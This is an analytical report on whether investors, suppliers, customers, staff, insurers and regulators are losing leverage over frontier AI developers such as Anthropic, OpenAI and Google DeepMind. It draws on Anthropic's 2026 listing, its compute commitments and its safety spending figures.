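# Windows of opportunity for outside influence over frontier AI developers before transformative AI

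## The claim that outsiders have limited time to influence AI companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some are young and have grown very fast. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. Anthropic launched its Claude models in early 2023 and took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, as Barnett and Scher note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

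California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier AI, also defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of firms the law covers. The state's technology department must review these definitions every year, the National Law Review notes, so the companies covered may change.

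Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out this definition in 2016, when the foundation was about to make AI risk a priority for its grants. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered the definition misread it, partly because it sounds like talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The definition refers to change on the scale of the shift to factories and steam power, or to farming, and another decade of strong growth in the software industry would fall well short of that.

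An outside actor is anyone who can affect a frontier developer without running it. Outside actors include governments, courts, investors, customers, chip suppliers, insurers, safety evaluators, donors and campaigners. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that journalists can also have a large effect by uncovering bad conduct. A company's own staff count only when they act in public or resign. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a study for the research institute RAND, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) judged that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, and proposed that large purchasers, investors and insurers build safety criteria into their dealings with developers.

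Leverage is how far a developer changes its conduct to get or keep something that an outside actor controls. According to *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies*, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC have no real competitors and supply products that AI companies cannot replace. But a supplier in that position has no leverage over safety until it makes its sales depend on safety and the developer changes its conduct in response.

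### The claim and its dates

A window of opportunity is a period in which the same effort by an outside actor changes a developer's conduct more than it would later. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, makes the most explicit claim that this window is short. Its analysis *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling* (2026) identifies 2025 to 2028 as the most important years because developers are setting their spending patterns, stock market listings are creating new accountability, and this may be the last period in which outsiders have real influence.

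The Longterm Wiki expected Anthropic to list, or first sell its shares on a public stock exchange, between 2027 and 2029. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after it raised more than $107 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares alongside it. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company. However, SpaceX had listed in June, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) counts it among the major AI developers.

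A wrong date for one company barely weakens the general claim, but it shows how easily someone who relied on the forecast could miss a window. A foundation that had planned to work on Anthropic's control structure in 2027, before the expected listing, would have started after the structure was in place and the shares were trading.

The forecast that OpenAI would file in 2026 or 2027 has held up better. In June 2026 the company sent the US securities regulator a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document that sets out a company's accounts, risks and control structure before a listing. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) gives no date for a listing and says some of the company's plans are probably easier to carry out as a private company. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to go public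 until 2027, so outsiders still have some time to influence the terms of the listing.

Others have made related claims, but they don't all mean the same thing. OpenAI's head of global affairs has written of a closing window for durable safeguards (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still halt AI development if they decided they had to, which is a narrower and more drastic question. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a "governance window" in which regulators can aim their rules well while a few large organisations are far ahead of everyone else. In that account, the window closes as high-performing models become as common as computers, which is nearly the opposite of the reason most people worry about. If that happens, outsiders could keep all their leverage over the frontier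 developers, but it would matter less because the capability would have spread elsewhere.

### Four premises

The claim is easier to test in pieces. It needs all of the following:

1. Outside actors can change what frontier developers do now.
2. The changes last.
3. Outside actors' leverage falls as transformative AI approaches.
4. Transformative AI comes late enough for the changes to take effect.

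At least one clear case shows that outsiders can sometimes influence developers. *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* recounts that the Japanese investment group SoftBank made an investment in OpenAI conditional on a change in the company's governance, and that OpenAI then attempted to convert to a for-profit structure. Evidence against outside influence would be a record of concessions that required no sacrifice from developers or that they had already planned. For example, a company that publishes a safety policy a month after a campaign may have drafted it before the campaign began. The best check is to compare similar developers, one under pressure and one left alone, but there are so few frontier developers that there will never be many such pairs.

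Whether changes last depends partly on path dependence, in which early events narrow what can happen later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern AI under uncertainty, argue that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect, and that changing course later is difficult and costly. If so, a rule won today should still be there when transformative AI arrives, which supports the claim. But they also give an example of a rule that lasted without staying effective, a 1992 US law on home taping of music that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Evidence against the premise that changes last would therefore include safety commitments that developers rewrite once the pressure lifts, and rules that stay in force but no longer affect what the companies do. Stickiness also preserves mistakes, which is one reason Winter and Bullock want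 governments to build expertise and legal powers now and leave most of the detailed rules for later.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of why outsiders' leverage might fall. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people. Labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output. Once AI does the work, the paper argues, strikes lose their force and households have less money to spend or withhold. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits also has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. The paper is about whole societies, so applying its argument to a single company takes a further step. That step is plausible because a developer whose models do its research has less to fear from a walkout, and *AI Behind Closed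 Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) warns that developers may increasingly keep their best systems for internal use.

The claim would be doubtful if developers came to need outsiders more each year, and there is already some sign of this. According to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026), Anthropic has payment commitments of about $901 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with roughly half due by the end of 2030. A company with commitments that large will need the support of investors, customers and chip suppliers for some time. Governments could also become more willing to act as models become more alarming, and political leverage would then rise as other kinds fell.

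Outsiders may do better to wait even if their leverage is falling, because early gains may not last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside actor will have half as much leverage in 2029 as it has today, but that only a third of what it wins today would survive until transformative AI arrives, while everything it won in 2029 would survive. Acting in 2029 would then secure half of what the actor could win today, while acting now would secure only a third. Anyone arguing for urgency has to show that leverage decays faster than early gains do, and this comparison is missing from most statements of the claim.

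The remaining premise concerns the lag between starting to use a means of influence and its effect on a developer's conduct. Winter and Bullock point out that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers, and that if they begin only when the risks are unmistakable, the "decisive window" will probably have closed. The claim therefore requires transformative AI to arrive late enough for slow institutions to act first, but soon enough that outsiders are already losing leverage. If it were decades away, outsiders would have plenty of time, and the years up to 2028 would not be special.

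Barnett adds that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. This is a sensible precaution, but the argument is weak support for a particular set of years, because it would have applied in 2023 and will apply again in 2030 if transformative AI has not arrived by then.

### What "closing" can mean

People who say that a window is closing may mean any of three things, and how much outsiders would lose by acting late depends on which one they mean.

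Outsiders' leverage over AI companies can shrink over time. Open Philanthropy put $30 million into OpenAI in its early years and was able to nominate a board member. *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* notes that rising valuations have since restricted that kind of influence to actors who can move many billions. $30 million is about 0.03% of the $107 billion that Anthropic raised around its listing. This kind of leverage shrinks gradually, so an outsider who arrives a year late gets less influence for the same money, but usually still gets some.

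A company's share structure can become hard to change. When Anthropic listed, the public could buy one class of share, while Google, Nvidia and other technology companies took another class with no votes. Outsiders could try to influence that arrangement while the company was drafting its prospectus. Changing it now may be possible, but it is much harder because it requires persuading the people who hold control under it.

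The chance to influence a particular decision can pass. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, thousands of people can download them within days. A law, a contract or an angry customer might have prevented the release, but outsiders can't recover the copies by putting pressure on the developer afterwards.

Barnett sorts fifteen developments that would make AI harder to restrain by how easily governments could undo them. Five are almost impossible to reverse, and these are mostly technical events, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six are difficult to reverse, and four are reversible, including the growing political influence of AI companies. These categories are one researcher's judgements and are not based on data, but they cast some doubt on the idea that outsiders have a last chance to influence AI companies.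 If the companies' political power can be rolled back, a fall in outsiders' leverage over them need not be permanent.

The Longterm Wiki's reasons mix the three meanings. Hardening spending patterns are an example of structure becoming fixed, while the last period of real influence is about shrinking leverage. New accountability from listings isn't a closing window, because public shareholders gain their rights on the first day of trading. A listing therefore opens a channel of influence through shareholders in the same week that it fixes the control structure.

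### Influence that does not make a developer safer

The four premises do not guarantee that outside influence promotes safety. SoftBank used its strong leverage as an investor for a commercial purpose when it set its condition. Ordinary investment may also work against caution, even when the investor means well, because the money lets a developer build larger models sooner.

The US Department of Defense has openly applied pressure in the other direction. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on the use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1. The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. ETV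 Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that only its actions counted. Over the summer, a federal judge in California had found a parallel action by the department unlawful.

The Pentagon has so far shown little leverage, in the sense used here, over Anthropic on this point. It has withdrawn contracts that the company would like to have, and Anthropic has kept its limits. People who think those limits are right have reason to be glad of that. If outsiders' leverage falls as transformative AI approaches, it falls for the Pentagon and SoftBank as well as for safety campaigners, and whether the world is worse off depends on which of them had been getting their way.

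## What AI companies need from outsiders, and how that need is changing

Whether outsiders are losing leverage depends largely on what AI companies still need from them. The standard framework for analysing this kind of dependence is resource dependence theory, which the organisational theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). No organisation makes everything it uses, so each depends on others for money, materials, labour and customers. An outsider gains power over an organisation by controlling something important that the organisation cannot easily get elsewhere.

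A resource's importance depends partly on its size and partly on whether the organisation could carry on without it. Electricity is a tiny part of a law firm's costs, but the firm would close within days without it. The outsider must also be free to decide who gets the resource. A supplier that sells most of its output to one buyer depends on that buyer too, so it cannot credibly threaten to stop selling. Pfeffer and Salancik add that the outsider must be able to see whether the organisation did as asked.

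Organisations try to escape this kind of dependence by stockpiling, finding second suppliers, signing long contracts or learning to make what they need themselves, and frontier developers are doing all four.

### Capital

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to prospectus passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Those holdings equaled about 93% of the total it had raised. The company reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but most of that came from accounting charges that grew as its valuation rose. Its operating loss was $693 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

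Investors can negotiate conditions before they invest. Afterwards, an investor without votes can only threaten to withhold further funding, and Anthropic has had little need of money from any one investor. The kind of investor leading its funding rounds has also changed. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the first round in 2021, which raised $124 million, according to Sacra's financial profile *Anthropic*. Four investment firms led the May 2026 round, which raised $65 billion, over 500 times as much. If one of the four had insisted on a safety condition, Anthropic could probably have found the money elsewhere. The listing then raised another $91.6 billion before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*.

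But Anthropic has committed to pay about $900 billion, mostly for computing power. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that arrangements without fixed amounts could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. Anthropic's cash and investments at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the listing, come to roughly $223 billion, about half of what it has promised to pay before 2031.

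The other half has to come from customers, lenders or shareholders, depending on how fast Anthropic grows. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year. Its commitments due before 2031 average about $105 billion a year. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, so a few more years of rapid growth would let Anthropic pay its suppliers out of sales without raising more money from investors. If growth stalled, it would have to raise money from investors or lenders to meet commitments that it mostly cannot cancel.

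So the compute bills restore investors' leverage only in a downturn. That is a difficult time to ask for more safety, because investors in a company short of cash will usually want it to release products sooner and cut whatever does not earn money. Anyone hoping to attach safety conditions to a rescue would need to draft them, and find investors willing to insist on them, well before the downturn.

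OpenAI probably needs investors more than Anthropic does, though its draft prospectus is confidential, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for it. The anonymous website Your AI Reference (2026) puts OpenAI's March 2026 funding round at $122 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic had raised in total by June. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) noted reports that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets.

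Google DeepMind, by contrast, is funded by its parent company, Alphabet, which has a large advertising business to draw on. Alphabet plans to spend around $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). No outside investor can make the lab's funding depend on its safety practices.

### Chips and cloud capacity

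Suppliers of computing power come closest to meeting all of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions. Taiwan has most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips, mainly at TSMC. According to Financial Express, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that factories elsewhere, including in the United States, are too early in their development to reduce this concentration much in the foreseeable future. Anthropic also warns that it competes for computing power with much richer companies, many of which build rival models.

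Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic while also investing in it, renting it computing power and selling its models through their cloud platforms. Customers on those platforms brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and Reuters calculated that the platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar. Amazon and Google also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic acknowledges that conflicts of interest could affect its access to computing power.

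Anthropic needs more from its cloud suppliers than from any other outsiders, but several things limit what they could demand. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller cloud firms, so no single supplier can shut it down. Its long-term contracts also bind the suppliers, so they have a better chance to set conditions when signing a contract than in the years after. If Google or Amazon cut Anthropic off, they would damage their own investments and lose a very large customer. Their shares in Anthropic also carry no votes.

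Amazon and Google also have a commercial reason not to impose safety conditions that would slow Anthropic down, because they sell it computing power and would sell less. If Google imposed such a condition anyway, Anthropic could reasonably suspect it of trying to hold back a competitor.

This dependence is falling slowly, if at all. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers in the first nine months of 2026, so the share had barely moved. Anthropic has a team working on custom chips, which Sacra puts at 15 people, but it would still need a factory to make any chip they designed. Google is better placed because it already trains and runs its models on chips it designed.

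### Customers

Anthropic has come to depend less on its largest customers. ITPro notes that two customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%. By the third quarter, customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue.

Anthropic's rapid growth limits the leverage of its top five customers. They accounted for 21% of third-quarter revenue, which was about $3.6 billion, or some $700 million each. But Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second quarter and the third, so even if all five had left, it would have been higher than in the second quarter. When growth slows, these customers will have more leverage even if they spend the same amount.

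Smaller customers are numerous and spread out. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September and together supplied 74% of revenue. About 40 million others supplied the rest.

Customers have shown that they can get AI companies to lower their prices. OpenAI has cut its prices for software developers aggressively, and Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Many companies use both firms' models and shift work to whichever is better for a task. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. These customers wanted cheaper models or a supplier that did not compete with them, and neither demand has much to do with safety.

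Some customers, however, give AI companies a financial reason not to enforce their own rules. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Enforcing its rules therefore costs it about as much as losing one of its biggest customers.

Customers also depend on developers. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, cited by ITPro, 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier switched off its service the next day. A customer in that position cannot threaten to leave, so the customers who could credibly make demands are those prepared to lose a supplier. When Anthropic received an order in summer 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models, it had to switch the models off for everyone, and one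 software executive told ITPro that teams already prepared to lose a supplier barely noticed.

Cibralic and colleagues at RAND think buyers could do much more. After reviewing the literature, interviewing people in business and civil society, and observing five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a scenario, they concluded that organizations could take on three roles under existing laws and market conditions. Developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI in risky settings would manage the technical risks, for example by writing safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough. Large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry groups would reward developers that manage risk well. Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies would help people through the economic changes.

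Only the second role gives outsiders much leverage over developers. Interviews and exercises can show whether a bank or a hospital chain can put safety criteria into its contracts, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI would change a training run to keep the business. Judging by the revenue figures, one buyer acting alone would probably not be enough to persuade them. A shared standard would have a better chance, particularly if Amazon and Google applied it to everything sold through their platforms. RAND advises smaller firms, among other things, to keep a list of where they use AI and make sure a person can override it. This may help indirectly, because a firm that knows where it depends on a model can plan how to replace it.

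### Skilled staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and annual revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and every developer wants to hire them. Developers' need for them makes resignations and staff petitions more influential, but that need could fall quickly if AI takes over their work.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and placed its research and development on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most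 of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person is needed.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Someone still supervises each of the tasks in the 26%, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the staff is becoming unnecessary. Cheap agents may also do tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, which would raise Claude's share of the work without replacing anyone. The index is also a prototype that Anthropic designed and applied to itself.

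The evaluation nonprofit METR has since looked at the same question from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In January 2026, CSET had complained in *When AI Builds AI* that knowledge of automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Outsiders now get more of these disclosures, but they still can't check most of them.

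Google DeepMind's figures look more modest. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), summarises the lab's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input. The share of changes that staff handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Based on a survey of twelve senior leaders and specialists, the lab found no significant overall speed-up in its research. Its index of model progress rose by 0.118 points a month after April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

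The two companies' numbers are compatible. Anthropic counts work that Claude mostly completes under supervision, while Google counts code changes that people hand over completely, which is a stricter test applied to a narrower activity. Both numbers are rising. The harder conflict is within Google. Mathur reports that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the recent leap in Gemini's abilities to AI's help in building its successors. Either things changed within weeks, the October survey missed something, or Kavukcuoglu was talking up his products. I would not put much weight on the interview until the lab publishes figures to go with it.

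Staff leverage depends more on what work is left to humans than on its exact share. At Google DeepMind, people still choose research directions, design experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how such work could limit the gains from faster coding. If half of a researcher's time goes on tasks other than coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding could at most double the researcher's output. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling, and the limit disappears if AI learns the other tasks too.

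While the bottleneck lasts, leverage should shift from the workforce as a whole to a few key employees. A walkout by a thousand engineers would do less damage than it once would have, but losing twenty people who can diagnose a failing training run might do more, since everything the agents produce now has to wait for them. Campaigners who hope for mass staff protest therefore have reason to act soon, while those who know a few senior researchers may have more time.

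It is very hard to say how much longer this will last. If the share of Google's code changes that are fully delegated to AI keeps rising by the same number of points each month, it will reach half in spring 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it will reach half around the end of 2027. Five months of data is too little to tell which projection is closer. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI expected AI to be fully improving itself within three to twelve months, which is faster than either projection.

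### Keeping the best models inside

Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research argued in 2025 that customers and regulators could lose leverage at the same time if developers stopped releasing their best systems. A company has each of its frontier models before anyone else can use it, and can put the model to work on AI research, replacing the company's scarcest and most expensive labour. Better research produces a better model, which does better research, so the leading company pulls further ahead. At some point it may gain more from using its best model privately than from selling access and showing competitors what the model can do.

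If a company does not release a model, customers cannot withhold payment for it, regulators whose rules apply at release cannot inspect it, and journalists and academics cannot test it. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the company would need its customers less, and outsiders could no longer observe its conduct.

There are signs that companies are responding to this incentive. Vihan Jain, who leads work on self-improving AI at Google DeepMind, has described a team asking for a quota of Argon's time when it would once have asked for chips. In that case, research staff and paying customers compete for the same capacity. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a video that the company would be a couple of models ahead by the time the public saw it. Anthropic sells its Mythos models only through restricted programmes, although the same underlying model is widely available with different safeguards.

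So far, though, developers are still releasing models quickly, partly because of their compute bills. Anthropic cannot pay bills averaging $105 billion a year with a model it keeps to itself. It could sell its second-best model, but customers would leave if a rival sold a better one. Withholding is therefore most attractive to a company that is far ahead or has another source of income, so Alphabet is more likely to do it than Anthropic or OpenAI. It would become more attractive to all of them if AI-run research started to earn money directly, for instance through drugs or trading.

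Regulators may lose less influence than customers if developers keep their models internal. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. Governments can also offer things that a secretive developer would still want. The Apollo paper suggests that companies could tell the government about their internal systems in exchange for access to energy and better security. Developers should need more of both as their models grow, so this source of leverage could outlast their need for customers.

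### When insurers could act as regulators

Frontier developers probably need insurance less than any other resource today. Anthropic has enough cash to pay ordinary claims, and it warns in its prospectus that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance coverage. An insurer that demanded safer practices could lose the developer as a customer.

Insurance can make companies more careless because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging more for riskier conduct, carrying out inspections, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety standards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these measures reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

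The answer depends first on how careless the company would be without insurance. A developer already has good reason to stop its coding assistant from deleting customers' files, because those customers would leave. It has less reason to prevent a catastrophe whose victims aren't its customers and whose damage may exceed everything the company owns. If a developer worth $200 billion caused $1 trillion of harm (both figures are invented), courts could recover at most a fifth of that from it, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to be careful. Trout finds other pressures that make developers less careful, including the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from safety research they did not pay for.

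Insurers also need a market that does not reward leniency. Critics of regulation by insurance point to cases where insurers underpriced risk to win customers or settled for box-ticking. Trout proposes a law requiring the few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers could not then shop around for a more lenient insurer, and as co-owners they would have a reason to watch each other because they would share the cost of each other's accidents. The law would also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they cover, because they provide no outside supervision.

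Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from more AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. The most obvious difficulty is pricing, because insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Coverage is also limited. In the invented example, a $100 billion policy would still leave most of the trillion dollars of harm uninsured, and no one would take that part into account. No policy can pay out after human extinction.

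Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless governments require it. Insurers' leverage would then come from the legal mandate at first and grow as they learned to assess developers, while customers and staff might be losing theirs. This could take a long time, since a legislature has to pass the mandate and the insurer has to raise capital and hire people who understand frontier models before it can refuse a developer cover.

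## How AI companies divide their spending between safety and capabilities

A developer's safety share is the part of its research compute or budget that goes to making models safer. The Longterm Wiki predicts that the spending patterns developers set between 2025 and 2028, including safety shares, will be hard to change afterwards, which is part of its case for a short window of influence. The most detailed public figures for testing this prediction come from Anthropic.

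### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic measured how much of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work during one week, July 13 to 20, 2026. The share was about 6% overall and about 12% within research led by AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work here includes alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), interpretability (finding out how a model produces its answers) and evaluation.

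Some work serves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, prevents accidents and also makes the model easier to sell. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic classified compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and so called its figures conservative. This rule makes it hard to accuse Anthropic of padding the 6% safety figure, but the figure doesn't show how much work advanced both equally.

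Measuring spending by compute also undercounts safety work that needs few chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A researcher can spend a month reading records of a model's behaviour and use almost no compute, while one large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. A company could put a fifth of its researchers on safety and still report that safety receives only 6% of its compute. However, outsiders can check compute, since buying and running chips produces contracts, invoices and electricity bills. Wheatley's (2026) *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* reports that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

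The gap between 6% and 12% is harder to interpret. AI agents may do a lot of testing, and the largest training runs, which are nearly all capability work, fall outside the research they lead. The two figures imply that AI-led research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% total. The figures also cover only one week, and a big training run that started or ended in a different week could change the share by several points. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor the measure, which would help with both problems.

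The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. If the 6% share held for all six months, safety research used about $360 million of compute, which is 4% of the compute bill and 2% of revenue. This excludes safety researchers' salaries.

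An investor could not work out how Anthropic divides its spending between safety and capabilities from its accounts alone. The accounts group most costs under serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, and they don't list safety work separately from other research and development. Anthropic also does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading in the newsletter thezvi, judged that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

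Estimates for OpenAI are coarser. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. Both shares include some safety work, but the estimates don't list it separately.

### The 20% pledge and the call for a third

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It disbanded the team set up for this work in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, following the resignations of the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that it never received the promised share.

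Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have mattered less over time, because the 20% applied to a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,000 chips, or 1.2% of what the company had by the end of 2025. The pledge would have been larger if "secured" also covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, as it may have, but its share of the company's compute would still have shrunk as the company grew. Anyone negotiating a similar pledge would do better to ask for a share of each year's compute.

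In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, but it covers only research compute, while a budget also includes salaries. Safety research probably spends more on salaries than on chips, but including salaries is unlikely to close the gap. If Anthropic spent as much on research staff as on research compute, about 60% of the staff spending would have to go to safety for the combined share to reach a third.

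### What long contracts fix

Long contracts for computing power are the most obvious reason to expect spending patterns to become harder to change. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* cited a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus and reported that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. It would have to pay about 80% of that whether or not it used the capacity.

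| Partner | Amount | Terms in the September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | Equipment leases that neither side can cancel except after a default |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036; similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033; no cancellation unless Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
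| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029; Anthropic can cancel most of it with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | more than $20 billion | Supply of computing capacity |

The deals with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $413.7 billion, which accounts for the 80%.

Other totals are counted differently. MarketWatch arrived at up to $807 billion in October, but according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, this tally mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic's own total, published in November, is higher, at about $900 billion. Some of the increase since September came from Anthropic enlarging its deal with xAI, now part of SpaceX, but much of it may come from counting more kinds of contracts.

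Anthropic filled in its table of contractual obligations 17 days before its shares began trading, which left outsiders little time to study the total. National Law Review found that the table had been blank in the first confidential filing, five confidential amendments and the first public version.

Bills of this size create a need for revenue. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic will owe SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which it expects in December 2026. That is nearly as much as it paid all its suppliers in an average month of the third quarter. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months before earning money from it, so it has to commit before it knows what it will sell.

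Anthropic needs revenue, and its customers switch easily to better or cheaper models, which pushes it to release new ones often. Its revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, which thezvi considered disappointing and blamed partly on models that had fallen behind OpenAI's. In September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

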